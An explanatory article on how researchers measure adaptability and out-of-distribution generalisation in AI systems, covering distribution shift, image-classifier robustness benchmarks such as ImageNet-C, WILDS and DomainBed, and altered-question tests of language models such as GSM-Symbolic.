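# Measuring adaptability and out-of-distribution generalisation in AI systems

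## What it means to adapt and to generalise

In artificial intelligence, generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. Adaptability is the ability to change behaviour and recover performance when a situation is new or unexpected. Most current AI systems learn from examples, such as labelled photographs, text from the web and recordings of people driving. No set of examples covers everything a system will meet in use, so developers, buyers and regulators need some way to find out how it behaves outside that set. To do this, researchers show image classifiers altered photographs, reword familiar questions for language models, put agents into games without instructions, run driving software through rare road situations, and sometimes ask experts for a rating. They do not all mean the same thing by "adapt" or "generalise", which causes some of their disagreements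 about scores.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a face detector that works well on every benchmark (a standard test with fixed scoring) but misses faces in close-ups, where the face fills the whole image. The training set contained no close-ups. The chapter also describes a startup, advised by some of its authors, that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The company had samples from patients but found healthy men hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students for comparison. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but it could do so by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, without detecting the disease. Nobody could expect it to be as accurate on real patients.

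### Distribution shift

Such failures are usually described statistically. Each input x (a photograph, a blood sample) has a correct answer, or label, y. The training data come from a distribution P_train(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and label. The data the system receives in use come from P_test(x, y). In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) call test data in-distribution when the two distributions are equal and out-of-distribution when they differ. The difference is called a distribution shift.

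Equality matters because of how training works. A learning algorithm adjusts a model f so as to make its average error on n training examples small:

(1/n) · Σ L(f(x_i), y_i)

Here L measures how wrong a single answer is. The developer wants a small average error over all the cases the model will be used on. With enough training examples from the same distribution as those cases, the average error on the examples approaches the average error over all of them. If the distribution shifts, this convergence is no longer assured, so a low training error does not guarantee a low error in use.

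The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y factors in two ways: P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y), where P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input. In the main types of distribution shift, one factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs might then have to classify cartoons. The pictures look different, but the correct labels for cats and dogs stay the same. The face detector's trouble with close-ups is another example.

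In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes rarer but its symptoms don't change. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, someone with the symptom has a 90% chance of having the disease. In a clinic where one patient in a hundred is sick, the chance is about 8%. A model trained on data from the first clinic will therefore raise many false alarms in the second.

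In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, and psychiatrists revise the diagnostic criteria for mental illness. Tamang and colleagues use the broader term "semantic shift", which also covers new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds sub-population shift, in which the groups in the data stay the same but their proportions change.

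No method can handle every shift. Dive into Deep Learning points out that if every "cat" became a "dog" overnight and the pictures stayed the same, nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone. A system can cope with a shift only when something stays constant across it, so the claim that a system "generalises out of distribution" is incomplete until someone names the shift. Even under covariate shift, the standard remedy can fail. It weights each training example by P_test(x)/P_train(x), so that cases which are common in use but rare in training count for more. The face detector's training photographs include no close-ups, so P_train(x) is zero for them, the weight is infinite, and reweighting the existing photographs cannot supply the missing examples.

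A system may still perform well on cases beyond the range of its training data, though researchers dispute how well AI weather models do so. These models learn from a few decades of past weather, so a record heatwave exceeds anything in their training data for that place. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that three such models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and that the errors grew with the margin of the record. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, think the test partly explains these results. The three models give a single forecast rather than a range of possible outcomes, and single forecasts tend to understate extremes. A model trained to minimise squared error, for example, learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If testers look only at days that turned out extreme, even a perfect forecast of that average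 will be too low.

One study tested four AI systems that produce a spread of forecasts, on land temperatures and winds in 2022, against local records from 1979 to 2021. It counted false alarms as well as misses. With the main reference dataset as the truth, the AI systems beat a leading physics-based system on heat and cold records at almost every lead time. For wind, their advantage shrank on more extreme records and at longer lead times. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports the same result for heat, but cautions that AI models may still have trouble extrapolating, though not enough to make them worse than the physics-based alternative. An apparent failure to generalise can come, at least in part, from how the testers chose their cases.

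### Robustness, generalisation and adaptability

People use "robustness", "generalisation" and "adaptation" almost interchangeably, but a system can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, an office delivery robot is robust if it drives as well as before, without any learning, when someone replaces the grey carpet with a blue one. It generalises to a new task if it completes its first delivery in a building it has never seen. It adapts if its performance falls when a locked door stops it, then recovers through learning or replanning as it finds another way round and takes that way directly the next time.

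Measurements of robustness, generalisation and adaptation also differ. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, gives a ratio for robustness: accuracy under changed conditions, such as reworded instructions or a tool that times out, divided by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) measures generalisation and adaptation separately in one experiment. The researchers gave their agent, AdA, a task that was not in its training. Its score with a single trial counts as zero-shot generalisation, and its improvement over further trials counts as few-shot adaptation. "Zero-shot" means without examples of the task or practice on it, and "few-shot" means with a handful. Learning in this sense need not involve retraining. A language model also learns when it picks up a pattern from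 examples in its prompt, though its weights stay the same.

Adaptability takes at least one more measurement than robustness, because a single score after a change can't distinguish a system that never faltered from one that failed at first and recovered. A system that needed ten more minutes to adapt also looks like a failure. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism, that researchers testing agents that learn from rewards mostly record changes in performance and don't examine how the agents adapt.

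### Competing definitions of adaptability

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats adaptability as one of four components of how agentic a system is, alongside the complexity of its goals, the complexity of its environment and its independence from human supervision. It defines adaptability as how well the system can "adapt and react to novel or unexpected circumstances". In the paper's example, an automated customer service system that follows rules is less adaptable than a human representative, who can deal with a request nobody foresaw. The definition is sensible as a description but gives little basis for measurement, because it has no unit and someone has to judge which circumstances count as unexpected.

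*Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the company Writer, defines an "adaptability delta" as few-shot performance minus zero-shot performance. An agent that goes from 60% to 85% on financial forecasting after seeing a few examples has a delta of 25 points. But suppose one system rises from 40% to 70% and another from 90% to 92%. The first has by far the larger delta, yet most people would rather use the second. A regulator who followed *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023), a policy paper for the European Union, would probably also prefer the second, because that paper treats good zero-shot or few-shot performance as the sign of adaptability.

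Both readings are defensible. The delta isolates learning but penalises a system for what it already knows. AlShikh and colleagues' comparison of four agent designs cannot show which reading is better, because they simulated all 3,000 task outcomes from performance levels they had assigned to each design beforehand.

With another delta, smaller is better. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) measures how far a model's score drops between command-line tasks and versions of them that contain something new. On one set of 140 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0 to 74.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-2.6 from 92.7 to 74.7. Kimi's drop is 4.5 points smaller only because it started from a lower score, since the two models did almost equally well on the changed tasks. On another set, GPT-5.5 had the smaller drop, 9.1 points against Kimi's 12.4. Any difference between two scores depends on where the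 system started.

Some researchers would make adaptability, rather than generality, the goal of the whole field. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human intelligence is not general. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, can be beaten by a program that is not particularly hard to write. They would replace "artificial general intelligence" with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

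Much of Goldfeder and colleagues' case is about measurement. Defining intelligence by what a system can do gives testers an ever-growing list of tasks, while defining it by what a system can learn gives them one obvious quantity to track, the speed of learning. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with finite time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That exchange is mostly about the word "general". Speed seems to be the weaker part of their case. Measuring it requires a unit (trials, hours, computing power) and a starting point, since a system that already knows a task appears to learn it instantly. François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which they name as the closest to theirs,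 corrects for prior knowledge and experience. They also leave open which tasks count as useful.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, presents adaptability as the missing stage between narrow and general intelligence and measures it by counting hyperparameters, the settings that a person chooses before training, such as the number of layers or the size of each learning step. A system is adaptive to the extent that it performs competitively across varied tasks without them. Kriuk concedes that no system with zero hyperparameters exists. The definition is useful because hyperparameters can be counted, but the count tracks how much work the builders had to do, and a face detector with no hyperparameters could still miss every close-up.

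Ying and colleagues define adaptation by the process: an adaptive system builds an internal model of an unfamiliar environment, including its rules, objects and causes, from limited interaction, and revises that model as it goes. They propose to test this with games whose rules are hidden or change during play. Their definition is the closest of these to how psychologists study people. It may also be the hardest to score, because a tester sees only the moves and has to infer the model behind them.

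### When nobody can inspect the training data

Whether a test is out of distribution depends on the system's training data. A cartoon cat is out of distribution for a classifier trained on photographs but in distribution for one trained on cartoons. Difficulty does not determine whether a question is out of distribution, because a very hard exam question may appear word for word in the training data, while a trivial one may be new. To show that a test is out of distribution, a researcher has to know what the system trained on.

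*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of GPT-4-written stories that should contain essentially no typing errors. The researchers then put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words. Typos are new to this model almost by construction, and the researchers control how many appear in its input, though the experiment is limited to a toy model.

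Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, which can include much of the public web. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a test is new to the model, and material that is new to the test's writer may already be in the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data, yet fail when the goal, the form of interaction or a hidden assumption changes. Broad training does help, since it makes familiar many cases that would otherwise have been out of distribution. But a good score may reflect only that coverage, and the tester cannot see where the coverage ends.

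*OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, measures how far its test material overlaps with the training data of open models, which anyone can inspect. It concludes, at 95% confidence, that the overlap is at most 5% for at least nine in ten open models, and uses this as a premise in an argument about closed models, whose training data is hidden. The argument holds only if closed developers collect their data much as open ones do, which outsiders cannot verify. Other test designers keep their questions secret, write new ones after a model's training has ended, or alter old ones. None of these protections is permanent, because once a test is public, the next model may train on it.

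### Terms for judging a test

Contamination occurs when test items, or close variants of them, appear in the training data, so that the test partly measures memory instead of generalisation. A test reaches saturation when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The remaining differences may be due to noise or mistakes in the answer key.

The construct is the ability the testers want to measure, as distinct from the score. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. Lassiter and Bent use the word for an agent's consistency over time and across repeated runs, but a measurement of an erratic agent can still be reliable in the sense used here. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. The startup's blood classifier could have been highly reliable,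 sorting the same samples the same way every time, while its score mostly reflected whether the donor was a student.

The same questions arise when people rate a system on a scale of levels. An added difficulty is that such scales are usually ordinal, so level 4 is above level 3 by an unknown distance. Validity is hard to establish for adaptability because the tester needs evidence that the situation was new to the system and that the system recovered by learning or replanning.

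## Image classifiers tested on changed data

The oldest way to measure out-of-distribution generalisation is to train a classifier on images from one source, test it on images from another, and report how far its accuracy falls. Most well-known tests of this kind date from 2019 to 2021, when the standard training set was ImageNet, about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Anyone could look through ImageNet, so researchers could say with some confidence what a classifier had not seen. They no longer have that confidence about the many models now trained on hundreds of millions of web images.

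### A second test set for ImageNet

A new test set can introduce a distribution shift even when its makers try to avoid one. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs of a similar age from Flickr, which ImageNet's makers had also used, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed a given object from grids of 48. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the resulting 10,000 images. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep-learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

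Sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point, too small to explain the gap in accuracy between the old and new test sets. Each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against a more worrying explanation, that years of tuning against the same test images had fitted the models to those images. If it were true, the later models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have gained little on new photographs.

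The remaining possible explanation for the lower accuracy is the choice of photographs. Recht and colleagues knew what share of workers had picked each photograph, and they built two more test sets from those picked more often. In the main new set, workers had picked the average photograph 73% of the time, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. In the set averaging 85%, accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original, and in the set averaging 93%, it was 2.1 points higher. All three new sets had correct labels and came from the same pool. This detail of data cleaning therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, more than the full range across the post-AlexNet models in the study.

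### Corrupted photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created a shift on purpose. Their test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's photographs, including camera noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions. For each corruption c, the score compares a classifier's error rates E with AlexNet's:

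CE_c = (E_1,c + … + E_5,c) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. The average over all 15 corruptions is called the mean corruption error. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50, a much stronger network, scored 76.7.

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%), so its lower error rate on corrupted ones could simply reflect a better classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compared how much each network's error rose between clean and corrupted images. On that measure, networks had barely improved from AlexNet to ResNet.

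### Hospitals, cameras and regions

Fog drawn by an algorithm may not resemble the changes a classifier meets in use. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts that had troubled people in particular applications, mostly but not only with images. The tumour dataset, for example, has tissue samples from five hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently, and the test hospital contributes nothing to training. These are the scores of ordinarily trained models on five of the ten:

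| Task and measure | What changes | Comparison score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in camera-trap photographs (F1, averaged over species) | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumours in tissue images (accuracy) | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Wheat heads in field photographs (accuracy) | New countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Land use in satellite images (accuracy in the worst region) | Later years | 48.6 | 32.3 |
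| Toxic online comments (accuracy) | Average replaced by the worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |

The size of each gap depends on the score used for comparison. For the cameras and hospitals, Koh and colleagues used the model's score on unused examples from its training source. That comparison would mislead for wheat, because the training fields are in Europe and the test fields in North America, and wheat heads are harder to pick out where the wheat grows more densely, whatever the model trained on. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture of both sources and tested both models on the same kind of field, so the 13.7-point gap is due to the training data. The comments gap is harder to attribute to a shift, because the worst of several groups would score below the average even without one.

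WILDS is evidence that real shifts can greatly reduce performance, but not that they usually do, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets with large drops. They also list realistic shifts that caused no appreciable drop, such as a change of location in object recognition for driving.

### Accuracy on the line

The regular relation between old and new ImageNet scores is common in other datasets too. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. For many shifts, the points lay almost on a straight line. R², which is 1 when a line explains all the variation, was 0.996 for the re-collected ImageNet and 0.984 for the satellite images. Training a model for longer, or on more data from the same source,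 moved its point along the line.

Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on that set is

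Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to the accuracy gives a linear function of s. This is true for both test sets, so each transformed accuracy is a linear function of the other. If the new test set is harder but has the same spread of difficulty, the line shifts down and its slope stays the same. The real data fit a line better after the transformation, though Recht and colleagues did not present this model as the true explanation.

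The pattern fails in some important cases. On the hospital data, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. The relationship is also weak when plain random noise is added to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with an R² of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, R² rose to 0.93. The slope can even turn negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that when training data contain both wrong labels and irrelevant features that a model can rely on, the models that do best on familiar data can do worst on shifted data.

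Where accuracy on shifted data rises linearly with accuracy on familiar data, a buyer can choose the model with the best familiar score and expect it to be the best after the shift too. But it is hard to tell whether this relationship holds without labelled data from the new setting, which the buyer often lacks. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that predict shifted accuracy without such labels. These methods fail when the groups in the data carry a strong spurious correlation (a link between a label and some irrelevant attribute), which is one of the cases where a warning would be most useful.

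### Effective robustness

If better classifiers nearly always do better on shifted data, a high shifted score does not prove that a model has any special robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed subtracting what the line predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on familiar data, acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted data, β is the line fitted to ordinary models, and ρ is the model's effective robustness. Suppose a model scores 75% on familiar data and the line predicts 60% on shifted data. If it scores 68% on the shifted data, its effective robustness is 8 points. Its plain accuracy drop is 7 points, which doesn't take into account how other models with similar accuracy on familiar data perform.

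A positive ρ does not guarantee a better classifier, because a training method can lower both accuracies while moving the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much the method changes a model's shifted accuracy. The two measures can have opposite signs. One group of models, trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that takes a model's worst result across several neighbouring video frames. Yet the models in this group built on ResNet-50 scored 8.5 points lower on that test, on average, than ordinary versions of the network.

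Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Robustness to artificial changes such as blur and noise rarely carried over to new, unaltered photographs. On those photographs, most methods intended to make models robust gave no effective robustness, meaning they did not raise accuracy beyond what a model's score on the original test set would predict. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. A network trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points above its predicted accuracy, while one trained on 300 million images from an internal Google dataset scored 0.23 points below.

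### Specialised methods and the choice of validation data

Researchers have proposed dozens of training methods meant to produce classifiers that work in unseen settings. Typically, the developer trains on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and the method rewards features that behave the same way in all of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that much of the reported progress came from uneven comparisons. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), used a testbed called DomainBed to compare eight such methods with plain training, which minimises average error over all the examples and ignores which domain they come from. The comparison covered seven datasets under identical conditions and required training 45,900 networks.

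Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the best specialised method averaged 67.2%. With a larger network, strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning, plain training beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them.

Tuning can make comparisons between methods unfair. Every method has settings, such as the strength of its penalty, and the developer picks them by checking candidate models on validation data held back from training. In ordinary machine learning those data resemble the test data, but here they cannot, because the test domain is supposed to be unseen. DomainBed compared three choices of validation data. The choice matters most on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is linked to the label differently in each domain. The specialised method in the last column, invariant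 risk minimisation, is designed to find features on which the same classifier is best in every domain.

| Source of validation data | Plain training, all datasets | Best specialised method, all datasets | Plain training, Colored MNIST | Invariant risk minimisation, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same domains as training | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| One training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
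| The test domain itself | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Invariant risk minimisation would appear to beat plain training by 18 points on Colored MNIST if it were tuned on the test domain and plain training were tuned on the training domains. The gain disappears when both are tuned on validation data from the training domains. If colour predicts the label in the validation data, a model that relies on colour gets a high validation score, so the developer keeps it. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes much of the weak performance of specialised methods in DomainBed to this effect. Invariant risk minimisation may be able to produce a good model, but a developer without test-domain data has no way to recognise it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

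Koh and colleagues tuned their models on a third set of domains, such as cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test data, and also found that specialised methods mostly did no better than plain training. On the hospital data, plain training reached 70.3% accuracy, while the three specialised methods reached between 59.5% and 68.4%. The clear exception was the toxic comment data, where giving extra weight to the worst-performing group raised that group's accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%.

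DomainBed's networks start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, except on its two datasets of digits. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that these weights may already carry information about the supposedly unseen domain. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that specialised methods suit simple misleading signals that change sharply between domains, such as colour, and have much less information to use when many subtle things change at once, as in most of DomainBed. Even with colour, the advantage shrank as training data grew in a Colored MNIST experiment. Invariant risk minimisation scored 72% against 69% for plain training with 500 training examples, and 91% against 90% with 2,000.

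### When the training data is the web

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned by matching web images to their captions. It did far better than ImageNet classifiers on sketches, paintings and other test sets that researchers regarded as out of distribution. Fang and colleagues found in 2022 that the cause was the make-up of its training data, not the amount of data, the captions or the training objective. This left open whether the variety of the data had taught CLIP more robust features or CLIP had just seen many sketches in training.

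Researchers have studied CLIP's generalisation by removing images from its training data and retraining it. In a first attempt in 2023, a team led by Prasanna Mayilvahanan removed near-copies of the test images, and CLIP still did well. But the reduced training set still held at least 11 million sketches, paintings and similar pictures. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) set out to remove all such pictures. They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from "renditions" such as drawings and paintings, and filtered about 200 million images down to 57 million photographs. Then they trained one CLIP model on the photographs and another on a random sample of the same size.

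The two models scored similarly on photographs, at 39.7% and 37.0%. On renditions, the photographs-only model scored 17.8% and the other scored 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the training photographs with renditions raised the rendition score to 40.8% and lowered the photograph score by less than a point. On most rendition test sets, the photographs-only model was only about 40% as accurate as a model trained on the unfiltered mixture, and this ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images.

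More than half of CLIP's apparent robustness to drawings therefore came from training on drawings. The true share may be higher, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues tuned the filter so that about 98% of the images it passed would be photographs, and any renditions among the rest would have raised the photographs-only model's score on renditions. Some real generalisation remains, since models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given score. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also reports that CLIP did better on a style left out of training when the rest of its data spanned many styles than when it was mostly photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold for much larger training sets, but nobody has repeated the experiment at that scale.

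Training on web data also makes effective robustness harder to interpret. The measure assumes that one dataset resembles the training data and the other doesn't, but CLIP's training data may cover sketches as well as it covers ImageNet's photos. Accuracy far above the trend line may then mean only that the model was trained on both kinds of image.

### Tests that may no longer be out of distribution

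ImageNet-C has the same problem. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a public collection of web images used to train many CLIP-style models, and easily found pictures with the noise, blur, weather and compression that ImageNet-C adds. They designed six more unusual distortions to replace them. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines.

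The evidence that these distortions are new to web-trained models is good but indirect. By one standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is 40 from it. Models also score much lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, although Li and colleagues concede that difficulty is only a proxy for novelty. These measurements support the claim that LAION-C is further from the training data than ImageNet-C, but they do not show that it lies outside the training data.

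Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. They saw each distorted image for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. In earlier studies people had beaten the models, but here the best models matched or beat the best people. I would be careful with that reversal, because Li and colleagues deliberately included distortions that are hard for human vision, so part of the change comes from the choice of test. The distortions are highly artificial, and Taori and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that models that do well on them will also do well on images from a new hospital or camera.

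Choosing test images by how a model scores them can make the results depend partly on which model was used. ImageNet-A, an older test still in use, consists of photographs that one ResNet-50 network got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, while stronger ones improve steeply. *OODBench* also uses a scoring model to sort its images. All the models tested did significantly worse on its harder shifted images than on ordinary ones, though some of that drop may come from the sorting.

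Researchers still use the older test sets. *CLIMP* (2026) reports an average score of 35.2% for a new CLIP-style design on five ImageNet variants, including sketches and ImageNet-A, 2 points above the best rival design. Such a comparison can rank designs trained on the same data, but it cannot establish that the sketches were new to any of them. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images by corrupting the images, and finds that larger models are not consistently more robust. The test measures robustness to blur, which is useful to someone choosing a model to read blurred photographs, whether or not the model trained on blur. It provides little evidence of how the model would handle a kind of image that was absent from its training data.

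## Language models tested on altered versions of familiar questions

Outsiders rarely know what a large language model was trained on, so some testers take questions the model answers well and change the wording, the numbers or one of the rules, while keeping the reasoning required the same. They then compare the model's accuracy on the two versions. If the altered questions are no harder, a drop in accuracy suggests that the model relied on something specific to the originals.

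Here is one question in four versions, adapted from an item that Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used in *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple:

| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice Friday's number. How many does he have? | 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 |
| New names and numbers | Mara picks 31 pears on Friday, 47 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice Friday's number. How many does she have? | 31 + 47 + 62 = 140 |
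| Irrelevant detail | The original, with a remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small | 190 |
| Changed rule | The original, with every number in base 9 | 44 + 58 + 88 = 212 |

In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. The right-hand column adds up to twenty, or two nines and two, so the solver writes 2 and carries 2. The left-hand column then comes to nineteen, or two nines and one, which gives 212. A solver who mistakenly works in base 10 answers 190. The irrelevant detail led o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, to a different mistake. It subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

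### Changed rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested four language models, including GPT-4, on eleven tasks with changed rules. It represents a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of assumptions behind the task, such as base 10. Ordinary tests vary x, but this study varied w. The models added two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, traced Python programs in which list indices start at 1 instead of 0, judged chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and gave chord fingerings for retuned guitars.

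A model might fail such a task because it misunderstood the instruction, so each task came with an easier question to check its understanding. In base 9, for example, the model had to name the number that follows a given one. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did substantially worse under the changed rules. In the most extreme cases, a model's accuracy at addition fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most scores stayed above chance, though, and models that did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the changed ones too. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and recall coexist in these models.

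The study's best evidence for recall is that all four models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked sums narrowed the gap between its accuracy in base 10 and in the other bases, but the gap remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

These scores describe models from 2023. Some critics had argued that language models fail at letter analogies when the alphabet is put in an arbitrary order. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that models can solve those versions too.

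A changed rule also tests only one kind of flexibility. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that a base-9 sum requires the solver only to apply a stated rule. Other "what if" questions require the solver to infer a hidden fact first. Suppose a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and a caller paid $31. The solver has to work out that the call lasted an hour before calculating what it would have cost at a flat $0.60 a minute. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when it only had to apply a change and 68.6% when it also had to infer a hidden fact. The extra step makes those questions harder for anyone, so the gap doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone.

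### Changed names, numbers and details

Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. They turned each question into a template with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of it. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Scores also varied between sets of questions that differed only in names and numbers. Google's Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

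Even then, new names and numbers barely lowered accuracy for some models, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama3-8B. Adding irrelevant details lowered it far more. Accuracy fell by over 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and significantly for o1-preview, one of the strongest models of the time. Mirzadeh and colleagues then showed models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant detail. This did not restore the better models' scores, though some weaker models improved a lot.

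They took all this as support for the hypothesis that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. But the scores show only that an irrelevant remark changes the answer. This could happen because the model matches patterns, treats every number in a school problem as relevant, or loses track of a quantity. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) therefore looks inside models for the components responsible for the failure. The hypothesis also depends on what "reasoning" means in an AI system. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where researchers showed their agreement with various claims by where they stood in a room, and there was almost no consensus on that meaning.

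### Noise and larger numbers

A test of 100 original questions is small. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would score anywhere from about 78% to 92% on most such sets, so a drop of three or four points may be noise. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models, all with openly available weights, and fitted this equation to each one's answers:

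log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·V + u

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, V is 1 for an altered question and 0 for an original, and u is the difficulty of the template, which is the same for an original and its 50 altered versions. The coefficient b is zero if altering a question makes no difference. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. Chance would produce about one such result in 20 tests, so the drop is probably real in several models, but it is much less widespread than the 2024 study suggested.

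Długosz and colleagues also found that the altered questions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder even when the reasoning stays the same. To account for this, Długosz and colleagues added a term for the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the numbers in a question. This sum is about 3.4 for the kiwi question, and would be 5.4 if 440 and 580 replaced 44 and 58. With the extra term, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

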